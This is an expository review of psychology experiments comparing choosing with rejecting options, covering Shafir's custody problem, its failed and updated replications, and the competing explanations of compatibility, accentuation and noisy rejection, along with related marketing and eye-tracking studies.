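The response times also don't fit well with Chen's explanation that rejecting uses up attention. If extra effort caused the noise, the gap in slopes between choosers and rejecters should be larger where rejecting took longer. But the gap was smaller among the workers, who took about 2.6 seconds longer per problem to reject than to choose, than among the students, who took no longer to reject. In two further experiments on Mechanical Turk, Chen set a time limit on each problem or forced people to wait before they could answer. Neither changed the effect noticeably. Chen takes this to mean that the effect is fairly automatic, but if rejecters were short of attention, extra time might have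 helped them. An eye-tracking experiment gave the explanation some support, since average fixations, a common measure of mental effort, pointed to more effort when people rejected. Most other eye movements hardly differed between the tasks.

Wedell used the same decisions to measure attractiveness, on his horizontal axis, and to draw his lines. Chen's fourth experiment avoided this problem by measuring attractiveness with ratings. 300 people saw one option at a time and rated how likely they were to choose it, or how likely they were to reject it, from 1 to 10. Plotting the decisions against these ratings gave much the same pattern, so the crossing lines don't depend on how Wedell measured attractiveness.

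These ratings also test compatibility more directly. If drawbacks weigh more when people think about rejecting, the enriched options should look worse to people rating how likely they were to reject. Chen reversed the rejection ratings so that a high number meant a liked option in both groups, and then found no significant difference between rating choice and rating rejection. Both groups rated the enriched options lower than the plain ones, at 5.2 on average compared with 6.3. This evidence is imperfect, because on the practice question a third of those rating rejection gave a sure gain of $60 the highest possible likelihood of rejection and had to be corrected. Ganzach mentions an older study he did with Yaacov Schul that found an effect consistent with compatibility in a judgment task, so whether compatibility affects ratings remains open.

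### What each account predicts

| Account | Combined share of a popular enriched option | Combined share of an unpopular enriched option | Can most people choose it and most people reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure invariance holds | 100 | 100 | No |
| Compatibility | Above 100 | Above 100 | Yes |
| Commitment (Ganzach's 1995 explanation) | Below 100 | Below 100 | No |
| Accentuation through justification | Above 100 | Below 100 | No |
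| Noisy rejection | Above 100 | Below 100 | No |

Compatibility makes a different prediction from both versions of accentuation when the enriched option is unpopular. In the 1993 experiments, only the candidate problem had an unpopular enriched option. Its choice and rejection shares added up to 113%, which favours compatibility, whereas the results for Ganzach's job candidates favour accentuation.

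The last column follows from how a lead changes under each account. Accentuation makes a lead larger or smaller but doesn't reverse it. If 70% of people choose an option, noise can reduce the share who keep it to 60% or 51%, so at most half of the rejecters give it up. Compatibility changes the scores, so a different option can lead. Most people will choose the enriched option and most will reject it if the typical person's switching point falls between the two weights, as it did for the traveller. Shafir's custody problem had this pattern, though only by a narrow margin.

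Neither Wedell's account nor Ganzach's derivation covers one exception, because both treat a group's preference as a single number. Suppose 60% of people mildly prefer the enriched option and 40% strongly prefer the plain one. When choosing, everyone answers accurately, so 60% pick the enriched option. When rejecting, people with a mild preference often make mistakes, and only 55% of them keep the enriched option. People with a strong preference rarely do, and just 5% of them keep it by mistake. Overall, 35% keep the enriched option and 65% reject it, so a majority chooses it and a majority rejects it without anyone giving drawbacks extra weight. This could happen in a custody case if some jurors slightly prefer a parent who travels a great deal and others rule that parent out. Majorities both choosing and rejecting the same option are therefore strong evidence for compatibility only if the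 two groups' preferences are about equally strong.

Both processes may also operate at once. Ganzach treats them as independent, with compatibility depending on how much an option's features vary and accentuation on how good they are on average. If compatibility adds *k* points and noise adds or subtracts *r*, a popular enriched option has a combined share of 100 + *k* + *r*, and an equally unpopular one has 100 + *k* − *r*. If an experiment found 115 for the popular option and 95 for the unpopular one, *k* would be 5 and *r* would be 10. A study that includes only popular enriched options can't separate the two effects.

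Ganzach therefore calls for a preregistered experiment, with the analysis fixed in advance, in which the enriched options are less attractive than the plain ones. He also suggests testing pairs in which the options are equally enriched but one is better. Compatibility gives no reason to expect choosing and rejecting to differ for these pairs, whereas noisy rejection implies that people will favor the better option less often when rejecting than when choosing.

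## Does the effect hold up when the experiments are repeated?

With Shafir's original wording, the effect mostly does not hold up. Two teams repeated his problems with far larger samples, and neither found the consistent pattern he reported in 1993. Shafir and a colleague then rewrote the custody problem and found the pattern twice, arguing that the old wording was outdated. The new experiments also help to distinguish between the explanations, because neither compatibility nor noise alone can account for all the results.

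### The custody problem in Many Labs 2

In 2018, Richard Klein and colleagues published Many Labs 2, a project that retested 28 psychology findings. They took only the custody problem from Shafir's paper and gave it to thousands of people in several countries. They found a small effect in the opposite direction, with the enriched parent's combined share below 100. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a public index of repeated experiments, quotes their conclusion that the result is incompatible with the idea that drawbacks weigh more when people reject. Ganzach notes that only three of the project's 28 results ran opposite to the original finding, and that this was the strongest of the three.

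Shafir replied the same year. According to Chandrashekar and colleagues, he objected that Klein and colleagues had tested one of the eight problems, had not varied the order in which the parents appeared, and had used descriptions whose meaning may have changed since the early 1990s.

The order of the parents could matter because some people tick whichever option comes first. If 5% of people do this on both questions and everyone else answers consistently, the parent listed first has a combined share of 105 and the other parent has 95. The 1993 wording lists the plain parent first, so a fixed order could push the enriched parent slightly below 100. But about 16% of people would have to answer this way to hide an effect as large as the original 19 points.

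*On the process and value of direct close replications* (Chandrashekar and Feldman, 2025) quotes more of Shafir's reply. Shafir wrote that at least two influences, compatibility and accentuation, seem to affect these decisions. He and his student Nathan Cheek had found it easy to produce both the 1993 pattern and the opposite one. He also explained that he had built his problems by creating enriched options that people preferred when choosing, then adding drawbacks so that people would also reject them. This method tends to produce popular enriched options, which is why only the candidate problem could separate compatibility from noisy rejection.

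### All eight problems in 2021

Chandrashekar and colleagues ran their experiment before they knew about Many Labs 2. They recruited 1,026 Americans, with an average age of 39, through Mechanical Turk. Choosing questions went to 514 of them and rejecting questions to the other 512. The researchers kept Shafir's descriptions and questions, varied the order of the options, and preregistered the experiment. Each person answered all eight problems with no filler questions in between, whereas the Princeton students had answered two or three problems. After each decision, participants rated both options from 0 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

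| Problem | Chose enriched | Rejected enriched | Combined share, 2021 | Combined share, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Custody | 54.3% | 47.5% | 102 | 119 |
| Holiday | 44.4% | 51.4% | 96 | 115 |
| Courses | 54.5% | 40.6% | 95 | 110 |
| $150 lottery | 81.7% | 31.3% | 113 | 125 |
| $100 lottery | 85.2% | 33.4% | 119 | 117 |
| Ice cream | 56.4% | 46.9% | 103 | 117 |
| Candidates | 9.3% | 70.9% | 80 | 113 |

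With groups of this size, a combined share near 100 has a standard error of about 3 points. The combined shares for the two lotteries are therefore clearly above 100 and the share for the candidate problem is clearly below it, while chance could explain the gaps in the other four problems. No problem had both a majority choosing the enriched option and a majority rejecting it.

The 95% interval for the custody result runs from about 96 to 108, which rules out an effect of the original size in this sample. Chandrashekar and colleagues calculate that their data are 7.7 times as likely if the effect is absent as if it is present. But Shafir's estimate of 119 came from only 170 people and had a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the two results are about two standard errors apart. The original effect may have been smaller than he estimated.

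Across eight problems, Chandrashekar and colleagues report an average effect of d = −0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.03. They count two problems as successful replications, two as reversals and four as showing no effect. The average is close to zero partly because the wording of the question had large effects in opposite directions on different problems. When they compared how many people ended up with the enriched option in each frame, the effect was 0.45 for the $100 lottery and −0.52 for the candidates.

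### A miscount in the three-lottery problem

The eighth problem, which is missing from the table, offered three lotteries: a 50% chance of $50, a 60% chance of $50, and an enriched lottery with an 80% chance of $150 and a 20% chance of losing $20. Choosers named the lottery they preferred, while rejecters gave up two lotteries, one at a time. In 1993, 61% of choosers picked the enriched lottery and 56% of rejecters gave it up at one of the two steps, a combined share of 117%. Chandrashekar and colleagues report that 68.1% chose it and 21.8% rejected it, a combined share of 89.9%, so they list the problem as a reversal.

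Chandrashekar and colleagues report rejection figures of 41.3%, 36.9% and 21.8% for the three lotteries, which add up to 100%. Each person in the rejection group turned down two lotteries, so percentages of people would add up to 200%. The figures therefore seem to be percentages of all 1,024 rejections, two from each of the 512 people. The rounding supports this, since 223 out of 1,024 is 21.8%, while no whole number out of 512 rounds to 21.8%. Using 1,024 rejections in the formulas from their supplement also reproduces both of their published test statistics for this problem, −4.32 and −10.00.

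If 223 of the 512 rejecters turned down the enriched lottery, the figure comparable with Shafir's is 43.6%. The lottery's combined share of choices and rejections would then be about 112, which is 3.8 standard errors above 100 and in the same direction as in 1993. This correction is an inference from the printed figures, and none of the published papers makes it. With it, three problems would show the original effect, one would show a reversal and four would show no effect. The average effect would rise from −0.01 to about 0.05, still far below the 1993 average.

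The correction also removes a puzzle, because a real reversal would have contradicted both compatibility and accentuation. Most choosers wanted the enriched lottery, so both explanations predict a combined share above 100. Ganzach suggested that a problem with three options is more complex and so makes rejecting noisier, but noisier rejecting would raise a popular option's combined share rather than lower it.

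### Popularity and the 2021 results

Chandrashekar and colleagues then tested accentuation on the seven two-option problems. Like Wedell, they measured each enriched option's popularity by its average support across the two frames, which ranged from 19% for the candidate to 76% for the $100 lottery. People favoured the popular enriched options more when choosing than when rejecting, and the unpopular ones less. The researchers found the same pattern when they used each person's own ratings instead of average support. They had not preregistered this test, which makes it weaker evidence than the main comparison.

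The published regression appears to have its labels for choosing and rejecting swapped. It codes choosing as 1 and rejecting as 0, which predicts that about 29% of choosers and 9% of rejecters would end up with the enriched candidate, but the actual figures were 9% of choosers and 29% of rejecters. The raw percentages still support the conclusion.

A simpler calculation of noisy rejection assumes that the same percentage of rejecters, but no choosers, answer backwards in every problem. An error rate of 24% reproduces the combined shares of six of the seven problems to within about two points. For the candidates, it gives 80.5, and the observed figure is 80.2. Random guessing by 48% of rejecters would fit equally well. The error rate was estimated from the same data, so the good fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. But it is only one number for seven problems, and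 it is almost the same as the 23% implied by Chen's first online experiment.

The courses problem doesn't fit. The enriched course was fairly popular, so its combined share should have been about 102, but it was 95. Perhaps postponing a course is too unlike rejecting one. The courses problem is also just one of seven, and chance might account for much of the gap.

The same data show little sign of compatibility, which should have its largest effect near an even split and push the combined share there well above 100. A straight line fitted to the seven combined shares against popularity gives about 98 for an enriched option with 50% support. The same calculation for Shafir's 1993 results gives about 116. Both lines depend heavily on the candidate problem, the only one in either set with a very unpopular enriched option.

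The ratings do not support compatibility either. People who had just rejected an option rated the enriched options about as highly as people who had just chosen one, with no difference larger than d = 0.09. Chandrashekar and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a precise test of compatibility, because people might weigh a drawback heavily while deciding and still give a balanced rating a moment later.

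### Updating the custody problem

Shafir and Cheek replied that the original wording of the custody problem no longer suits the experiment. They compared it with the Downs and Shafir study, in which 61% of Americans judged Ronald Reagan more confident than John Major, then a recent British prime minister, and 71% judged him more insecure. Reagan is less famous now, so repeating the study with the same names might show no effect, even if people still judged familiar figures in the same way. The custody problem might have become outdated too, because it depends on the plain parent seeming neutral.

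Researchers asked 172 people on Mechanical Turk to rate each feature of the two parents from −5 (highly negative) to 5 (highly positive), and another 164 people to rate additional features. The plain parent's features, which people in the original pilot reportedly saw as neutral, all had positive scores: 1.24 for average income, 1.74 for average health, 2.03 for average working hours, 2.42 for reasonable rapport with the child and 2.62 for a relatively stable social life. The enriched parent's income scored 2.78 and the very close relationship with the child 4.24, while the social life scored −0.44, the work travel −1.85 and the health problems −0.19.

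Neither side of the dispute has put these ratings into the compatibility formula. Doing so gives the plain parent 10.05 points of advantages and no drawbacks, and the enriched parent 7.02 points of advantages and 2.48 of drawbacks. The plain parent therefore scores higher however the formula weights advantages and drawbacks, and someone who simply added up the average ratings would favor that parent whichever question they were asked. People clearly don't do that, since 54% of choosers in 2021 still gave custody to the enriched parent. They probably gave the close relationship much more weight than its rating suggests. Still, the ratings show that the plain parent now has strong advantages.

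The 2021 ratings suggest the same. Chandrashekar and colleagues found that people rated the plain parent about 3.5 out of 5, between "slightly good" and "good", and as high as the enriched parent. Most of the other plain options scored above 3. The only plain option close to the middle of the scale was the 20% chance of winning $50, at about 2.7, and that problem had the highest combined share, 119. This fits Shafir and Cheek's argument, but the enriched option in that problem was also the most popular, so accentuation predicts the same result.

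Shafir and Cheek used the ratings to write two new versions of the problem. For the first, they looked for five almost neutral features for the plain parent, and gave the enriched parent three clear advantages and two clear drawbacks. For the second, they kept the enriched parent unchanged from 1993 and replaced the plain parent's three most positive features. They preregistered both experiments and recruited 600 people for each on Prolific, another online recruitment site. They excluded those who failed an attention check or did not confirm that they had answered properly.

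| Version | Plain parent | Enriched parent | People | Awarded custody to enriched | Denied custody to enriched | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New features | Not great at telling jokes, travels occasionally, has minor insomnia once in a while, mild dietary restrictions, did not finish college | Fairly close relationship with the child, above-average income and light working hours, but has a couple of drinks almost every night and is not very strict about household rules | 552 | 71% | 57% | 128 |
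| 1993 enriched parent | Average income and health, travels occasionally, not very strict about household rules, occasionally goes out for a drink or two with friends | As in 1993 | 564 | 67% | 52% | 119 |

The combined share is 6.6 standard errors above 100 for the new features and 4.4 above for the version with the 1993 enriched parent. The combined share of 119 is also the same as Shafir found in 1993. Shafir and Cheek add that they ran the original wording again in 2021 and did not get the 1993 result. This makes it less likely that the other teams failed because they ran the experiment badly, and more likely that the wording matters.

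### Whether updating the materials is a fair test

Chandrashekar and Feldman welcome the new experiments but object to the conclusions drawn from them. Shafir and Cheek say that how positive or negative the features seem has changed, but Chandrashekar and Feldman argue that nobody can tell what it has changed from without the 1993 ratings. Nothing in the 1993 paper indicated that the features should be re-rated before repeating the study, so the replicators could not have known to do it. The rewritten versions cover only one of the eight problems. Shafir and Cheek also did not preregister their rule for picking features, including how close to zero a rating had to be to count as neutral.

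This gave the authors a lot of freedom, because the nearly 40 new features in their surveys could be combined into a huge number of pairs of parents. If they had tried many pairs and reported only the successful ones, their results would exaggerate how common the effect is. But they say they chose features by their ratings before running the experiments, and nothing in the paper suggests otherwise.

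Even if someone tried a hundred pairs of options, chance alone would almost never produce a result 6.6 standard errors above 100. But selection could lead them to pairs for which the effect really is strong, leaving open how strong it is for an ordinary pair. The new results are therefore good evidence that choosing and rejecting can give different answers, but weak evidence about how often they do.

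The worry about falsifiability is harder to answer, because if every failure is blamed on the materials, no failure can count against the theory. Rating the features first partly solves this, since researchers can then decide whether a problem is suitable before they see the result. But Shafir and Cheek's two versions don't meet the same standard. In the first, every feature of the plain parent scored within 0.55 of zero. In the second, average health scored 1.74, and the effect still appeared. The plain parent's features average about 0.5 in that version and about 2.0 in the original. If non-neutral features spoiled the original, the effect must fade somewhere between those values, but nobody has predicted where.

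Chandrashekar and Feldman also argue that old materials often still work. Their team has repeated more than 120 classic studies, mostly with little or no change to the wording, and over 60% of the replications succeeded. One was of a 1997 study by Shafir, Peter Diamond and Tversky of the money illusion, people's tendency to think about sums of money without adjusting for inflation. It replicated well even though its amounts were dated. This is a good reason not to assume that every old experiment has stopped working, but the money-illusion problem isn't closely comparable to the custody problem. It still works if the salaries look low, whereas the custody problem stops testing compatibility if the plain parent starts to look attractive.

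Chandrashekar and Feldman are also puzzled that Shafir and Cheek ran the original wording themselves if they thought it was unsuitable. Shafir and Cheek may have wanted to know whether it still worked, but they published only a brief mention of the outcome. The details are in a companion manuscript by Cheek and Shafir, *Further exploring choosing versus rejecting*, which they cite without naming a journal. They say it includes several more problems, among them a revised holiday problem, and finds roles for compatibility, accentuation and simple response errors. In their 2025 reply, Chandrashekar and Feldman asked for the materials and data from this work. That request matters more than the argument about definitions, because a full list of attempts would show how often a rewritten problem fails.

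An independent team could also settle much of this by writing its own descriptions of parents based on new ratings. The FLoRA atlas lists no replication of Shafir and Cheek's experiments, but according to the atlas, a missing entry means only that nobody has indexed one.

### Testing the explanations against the results

Ganzach attributes the difference between the 1993 and 2021 results partly to the participants. He argues that Mechanical Turk workers tend to be less motivated than Princeton students and probably have weaker verbal skills, so they would find the rejecting question harder and answer it more noisily. He also points out that the two lottery problems, which replicated, depend less on changing social attitudes than the other five two-option problems. With the corrected count for the three-lottery problem, all three lottery problems show the original effect, which strengthens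 his point. But the lotteries also had the most popular enriched options in 2021, so popularity explains these results as well as cultural change does.

Ganzach concludes that none of the studies he reviews that compare an enriched option with a plain one supports compatibility over accentuation. He counts Many Labs 2, the 2021 replication and a 2019 study of food choices by Reijnen, Kühne, Stöcklin and Wolfe among the results that accentuation explains and compatibility does not. However, his reference list does not include Shafir and Cheek's 2024 paper, which contains the best evidence for compatibility.

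The candidate problem gave opposite results in its two runs. In 1993, the enriched candidate, who was unpopular, had a combined share of 113, as compatibility predicts. In 2021, the figure was 80, as accentuation predicts. The difference is nearly eight standard errors, so chance can't explain it. The wording of the questions may have contributed. In 2021, Chandrashekar and colleagues asked which candidate people would decide to vote for, or to not vote for, so the two versions differed only by the word "not". If 24% of the people asked the "not" version missed that word, 71% would have rejected the enriched candidate, as happened. The Princeton students in 1993 can't have missed it often, because 92% of them rejected that candidate.

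Compatibility alone can't bring a combined share below 100, so something else must have affected the 2021 results. Noisy rejection is the obvious candidate.

Random guessing is not enough, however, to explain the result of the first of Shafir and Cheek's updated problems. Since 71% of choosers awarded custody to the enriched parent, guessing could raise the percentage denying that parent custody from 29% to at most 50%. The observed figure was 57% of 280 people, which is about 2.3 standard errors above 50%. If everyone guessed, chance would produce a figure that high about once in a hundred experiments, and far less often if some people knew what they wanted. These calculations use the paper's percentages and group sizes but do not appear in it.

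Misreading could push the share of the rejecting group who denied custody to the enriched parent past 50%, but only if two thirds of the group answered backwards, about the same implausible rate that the 1993 result would require. At the 24% error rate that fits the 2021 data, the share would have been only about 39%.

Unequal strength of preference is a more plausible alternative explanation. Perhaps most people mildly preferred the enriched parent, while a minority felt strongly that a parent who drinks almost every night should not have custody. If the 29% who preferred the plain parent never made a mistake, about 39% of the others would have to deny custody to the parent they preferred for the enriched parent's denial rate to reach 57%. Since half of guesses would be right by chance, nearly four fifths of the others would have to be guessing. This seems unlikely for people who had passed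 an attention check, but no one has measured how strongly participants in this experiment felt.

In the version with the 1993 enriched parent, 52% of 283 people denied custody to the parent whom 67% of the other group had chosen. That 52% is only 0.7 standard errors above 50%, so it doesn't establish that a majority would reject that parent. The result is still hard to explain by noise alone, because people would have had to reject almost at random. With the 24% error rate, the percentages choosing and rejecting the parent should add up to about 108 in this version and 110 in the one with new features, but they added up to 119 and 128. The differences of 11 and 18 points are a rough estimate of what compatibility adds. The error rate comes from a different group of people, and if the Prolific participants were more careful, compatibility would account for more.

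The same method gives a rough estimate of how much of the 1993 effect might have been noise. In the six two-option problems with a popular enriched option, the combined share averaged 17 points above 100. If Princeton students had answered backwards as often as the 2021 workers, those mistakes would account for about 10 of the 17 points. Judging by the candidate problem, the students probably made fewer mistakes, so noise probably contributed less than that.

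Both processes therefore seem to be real, though the evidence for noisy rejection is broader. It comes from several teams and many kinds of problem, while the best recent evidence for compatibility comes from one laboratory and one scenario. Shafir and Cheek's updated enriched parents were also popular, so an updated candidate problem would be a cleaner test. If researchers re-rated the features and wrote an enriched candidate whom only about 30% of people would choose, the 24% error rate would imply a combined share of about 90. A combined share well above 100 would then be strong evidence that people weigh drawbacks more heavily when they reject.

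## What else changes when people reject instead of choose?

Shafir's problems pair an enriched option with a plain one, but most decisions don't have that structure. Marketing researchers and neuroscientists have also compared choosing with rejecting for apartments, phones, faces and kitchen gadgets, and some concluded that people think harder when they reject. That is hard to reconcile with noisy rejection, which implies that people make more mistakes when rejecting.

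### Whether rejecters think more carefully

Sokolova and Krishna (2016), in *Take It or Leave It*, argue that rejecting options makes people rely more on deliberate thinking than choosing does. They tested this with well-known decision biases that get weaker when people think carefully. If they are right, these biases should be weaker among people who reject.

In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 72% of people chose the safe programme when they read about lives saved, but only 22% did when they read about deaths. Sokolova and Krishna found that people's preferences were more consistent across the two descriptions when they rejected a programme instead of choosing one. They found the same for financial decisions, including some with real money at stake. People who rejected options also made better shortlists from hotel reviews and more rational decisions about mobile phone plans.

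Either careful thought or carelessness could produce the disease result. Suppose 24% of rejecters answered backwards, the rate that fits the 2021 replication of Shafir's problems. The 72% would fall to 61% and the 22% would rise to 35%, so the gap between the two versions would shrink from 50 points to 26. The rejecters would look more consistent without having thought any harder. The hotel result is better evidence of careful thought, because random mistakes should make a shortlist worse.

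Sokolova and Krishna's last two experiments also suggest that rejecting makes people think more carefully. Rejecters who were mentally depleted, or whom the researchers encouraged to rely on their feelings, decided much as choosers did. If mistakes had been hiding the biases, depleted rejecters should have made more mistakes and shown even weaker biases. The depletion result calls for caution, though, because depletion effects have a poor record in replications. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues repeated a depletion experiment in 23 laboratories and found an effect close to zero.

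### Options that go against a person's preferences

Laran and Wilcox (2011), in *Choice, Rejection, and Elaboration on Preference-Inconsistent Alternatives*, suggest that the extra thought is about the option people expect to turn down. They assume that people start with a preference. For example, someone who needs a phone for work leans towards the one with business features, and if she is choosing, she mostly studies that phone. If she is rejecting, she studies the other phone because she expects to turn it down. She may then notice that it has a good camera and plenty of games, and end up keeping it.

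In their first experiment, 163 students decided between an $850 apartment far from any nightlife and a similar $940 apartment close to it. Some first unscrambled sentences containing words such as "bargain" and "frugal", which was meant to make them lean towards the cheaper apartment. In the second experiment, 240 students said whether they would take an iPad or cash if they won a draw, and one of them really would win. In the third, 290 students decided between the apartments, and some of them saw descriptions with the same flaw added to both.

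| Experiment and condition | Option | Chose it | Rejected it | Combined share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: neutral words | Apartment near nightlife | 75.6% | 69.4% | 145 |
| 1: words about saving money | Apartment near nightlife | 36.1% | 36.0% | 72 |
| 2: 16 GB iPad or $300 | iPad | 64.0% | 63.6% | 128 |
| 2: 32 GB iPad or $300 | iPad | 89.7% | 68.4% | 158 |
| 2: 16 GB iPad or $350 | iPad | 61.1% | 87.9% | 149 |
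| 3: no added flaw | Apartment near nightlife | 67.2% | 64.3% | 132 |
| 3: both apartments outdated | Apartment near nightlife | 66.1% | 56.1% | 122 |
| 3: neither apartment has a pool | Apartment near nightlife | 38.3% | 27.0% | 65 |

In all eight conditions, most rejecters turned down the option that most choosers picked. Noise can't explain this if it only pulls answers towards an even split. The results are also hard to explain by compatibility, which predicts that the apartment near nightlife should never have a combined share below 100, because it has a bigger attraction and a bigger drawback than its rival. Its combined share was 72 among students who had read words about saving money.

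The most surprising reversal involved a pool, which neither apartment had. A pool matters to someone who wants a fun place to live, so Laran and Wilcox expected choosers, who were studying the livelier apartment, to hold the lack of a pool against it. They expected rejecters, who were studying the cheaper apartment, to hold it against the cheaper one. Both predictions were correct. An outdated interior, which has less to do with fun, changed little.

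Two results don't fit the idea that most rejecters forgot the task and named the option they wanted. Forgetting would explain why, in half of the conditions, rejecters named each option about as often as choosers did. But when the cash rose from $300 to $350, the percentage of rejecters naming the iPad rose from 64% to 88%, whereas it should have fallen slightly if they were really choosing. Rejecters also remembered different features from choosers in the first experiment. After neutral words, choosers listed an average of 5.1 features connected with fun and 3.0 connected with thrift, while rejecters listed 3.3 and 4.6.

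Laran and Wilcox also let students in the second and third experiments revise their decisions after 45 minutes of other work. Two of the 240 did so in the second experiment and none of the 290 in the third, which the researchers take as evidence that the original decisions weren't mistakes. But the students answered the same kind of question again, which weakens this evidence. Anyone who had misunderstood the question could have done so twice, and a student who remembered the first answer might have repeated it.

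The main difficulty is the size of the effects. A combined share of 145 is larger than any Shafir reported, and neither the 2021 replication nor Chen's 30 problems showed majorities reversing in every condition. Chance can't explain gaps this large, even with only about 40 to 50 students in each group. Laran and Wilcox expect reversals mainly when preferences are weak and both options are appealing, and their apartments may fit unusually well. In a pretest, students said they would pay $940 on average for an apartment near nightlife, and the researchers set its rent at exactly that, so the average student should have been close to indifferent.

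Their fourth experiment tested whether rejecters need spare attention to reconsider. While deciding about the apartments, 274 students kept either a four-digit or a nine-digit number in mind. Rejecters with the longer number were less likely to end up with the apartment that went against their leaning. This agrees with Sokolova and Krishna's depletion result. It fits poorly with Chen and Proctor's explanation of noisy rejection, because if rejecting uses up attention, people should make more mistakes when they have less to spare.

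### Pleasurable purchases and optional extras

In 2000, Ravi Dhar and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that people favour pleasurable goods over useful ones more strongly when deciding what to give up than when deciding what to acquire. In Laran and Wilcox's summary of the explanation, someone choosing looks for an option that is easy to justify, which favours the useful one, whereas someone giving up an item dwells on the pleasure it would have brought. Asking people to think of reasons for their decision removed the effect.

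This conflicts with the apartment study, in which students who had read neutral words preferred the livelier apartment when choosing and the cheaper one when rejecting. Laran and Wilcox argue that rejecting favours whatever goes against a person's leaning, so it should increase indulgence only among people who lean towards restraint. They cite a 2010 study by Parthasarathy Krishnamurthy and Sonja Prokopec in which rejecting led people to eat more dessert, but less if they had first set a budget for treats. Dhar and Wertenbroch's result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that rejecters rely less on their feelings, unless people have to reflect to appreciate the pleasure of an item.

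Giving something up can also feel like losing it. A shopper who imagines already owning a box of chocolates and a pack of batteries may miss the chocolates more, however carefully she thinks. Part of Dhar and Wertenbroch's effect may therefore come from imagined ownership rather than from rejecting.

The starting point matters even more in three studies by Park, Jun and MacInnis (2000) on products with optional extras. Some consumers started with a basic model and added the extras they wanted, while others started with a fully loaded model and removed the extras they didn't want. Those who removed extras ended up with more of them and a higher total price. This held for extras at different price levels and for cheaper and more expensive kinds of product.

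Both groups could have reached any combination of extras, so procedure invariance implies that they should have ended up with the same ones on average. But the groups also started from different models. An extra that a customer barely thinks about stays off the basic model and on the loaded one, so inattention alone would leave people who started with the loaded model with more extras. To isolate the effect of the question, an experimenter could show everyone the same list with nothing selected and ask half of them to mark what they want and half to mark what they don't.

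The effect has had some later support. *Choosing Versus Rejecting: The Effect of Decision Mode on Subsequent Preferential Choices* (Yoon and Venkatraman, 2025) cites studies by Biswas and Grau (2008) and Lu and Jen (2016) that also found people bought more or paid more when they rejected. *To Choose or to Reject* (Nagpal, Lei and Khare, 2015) reports that the task can change the kind of extras as well as the number. When people customised food, the balance of healthy and unhealthy ingredients depended on whether they chose ingredients or removed them from a prepared set.

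### Confidence when the task suits the options

Most experiments on choosing and rejecting use options that people would be fairly happy to have. It is natural to ask people which of two nice holidays they would choose, and a little odd to ask which they would turn down. When both options are unpleasant, it is odd to ask which one they would choose.

Meloy and Russo (2004), in *Binary choice under instructions to select versus reject*, measured how choosing and rejecting affected people's commitment to their decision, how strongly they rated the options' features, and how far they distorted new information to favour the option they already preferred. Their first experiment supported earlier ideas about why choosing and rejecting differ, but the results reversed when both options were entirely negative. People exaggerated the differences between options more when choosing between two good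 ones and when rejecting one of two bad ones.

Meloy and Russo's evidence suggests that people distinguish most sharply between options when the task suits them, as when choosing between good options or rejecting bad ones. Choosing therefore doesn't sharpen differences in general, as it would if accentuation came from a stronger need to justify choosing, which was Wedell's explanation. If the same pattern applies to mistakes, rejecting should be noisier than choosing for good options, with the reverse for bad ones.

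Yoon and Venkatraman describe a 2008 experiment by Anish Nagpal and Krishnamurthy in which people chose faster between two attractive options than between two unattractive ones, and rejected faster when both options were unattractive. People also reported less difficulty and remembered more of the options' features when the task suited the pair. Alexander Chernev argued in 2009 that people who focus on achieving gains are more confident when choosing, while people who focus on avoiding harm are more confident when rejecting.

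*Rejecting a Bad Option Feels Like Choosing a Good One* (Perfecto, Galak and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest set of experiments, with 4,151 participants in total. In the first, participants looked at pairs of faces. They were more confident when they chose between attractive faces or rejected one of two unattractive faces than when they rejected an attractive face or chose between unattractive ones. They also estimated that more people would agree with them. A second experiment used positive and negative words, and the size of the effect depended on how extreme the words were.

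Perfecto and colleagues' explanation is that a matching question makes the decision feel easier, and people mistake this ease for a sign that their answer is right, so they expect others to agree. The extra confidence therefore needn't mean that the decision is any better. Two people could prefer the same face to the same degree and differ in confidence only because one was asked a mismatched question. Laran and Wilcox also found that people can feel much the same about different outcomes. In their iPad experiment, choosing and rejecting led to very different decisions, but the students were about equally satisfied with them.

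### Where people look

Eye-tracking can show which option a person is considering before they answer. People look longer at the option they are about to choose, but in an ordinary choice this is also the option they like more. They may look longer because valuable things attract the eye, or because they look at whatever the task requires them to find. Asking people to name the option they like least separates these explanations, because the option they must find is then the one they value less.

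Sepulveda and colleagues (2020), in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, recorded people's eye movements while they named the item they liked more or the item they disliked more. The researchers concluded that the task directs attention, so people look mostly at the better item when asked which they like more and at the worse item when asked which they dislike more. They also concluded that looking at an item helps people gather evidence for naming it. Kovach, Sutterer and colleagues (2014), in *Two systems drive attention to rewards*, similarly found that gaze moved towards the item a person would eventually select, whether to keep or to discard it.

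Brain activity also seems to depend on whether people are choosing or rejecting. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, asked people to pick either the best or the worst of several options. How well the options fit the task explained both behaviour and brain activity better than how rewarding they were. Signals that earlier researchers took to measure how much someone wants an item may therefore partly reflect how well it fits the task.

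These experiments support the general idea behind compatibility, that the question directs people's attention. But they used whole items, such as pictures of faces or products, and looking longer at a product doesn't show whether the person is thinking about its advantages or its drawbacks, so the experiments can't confirm that rejecters give drawbacks more weight.

People also look at their options somewhat differently when they reject than when they choose. Yoon and Venkatraman describe two studies, by Schotter and colleagues in 2010 and by Mitsuda and Glaholt in 2014, in which people looked longer at the item they were about to choose or reject, but the difference was larger when they were choosing. An earlier poster by Yoon and Venkatraman describes rejecters as searching more comprehensively. Rejecters may look more evenly at both options because they are more thorough, or because they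 are less sure what they are looking for.

### A test of noise using everyday products

In their own experiments, Yoon and Venkatraman tested whether people later prefer an item more if they chose it than if they kept it by rejecting the alternative. In the first, 72 students chose or rejected one of two products in each of 48 categories, such as flash drives. They then said whether they would rather buy the product they had ended up with or a new one. Choosers preferred the earlier product 70% of the time and rejecters 64%.

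The benchmark here is about 67% rather than 50%, because if three products come in no particular order, a student's favorite of the first two will also be their favorite of all three two times out of three. Choosers therefore seem to have become slightly fonder of what they chose, while rejecters did not. In a follow-up with 800 Mechanical Turk workers and a single set of sweets, the difference between choosing and rejecting was in the same direction but only just significant (p = 0.049).

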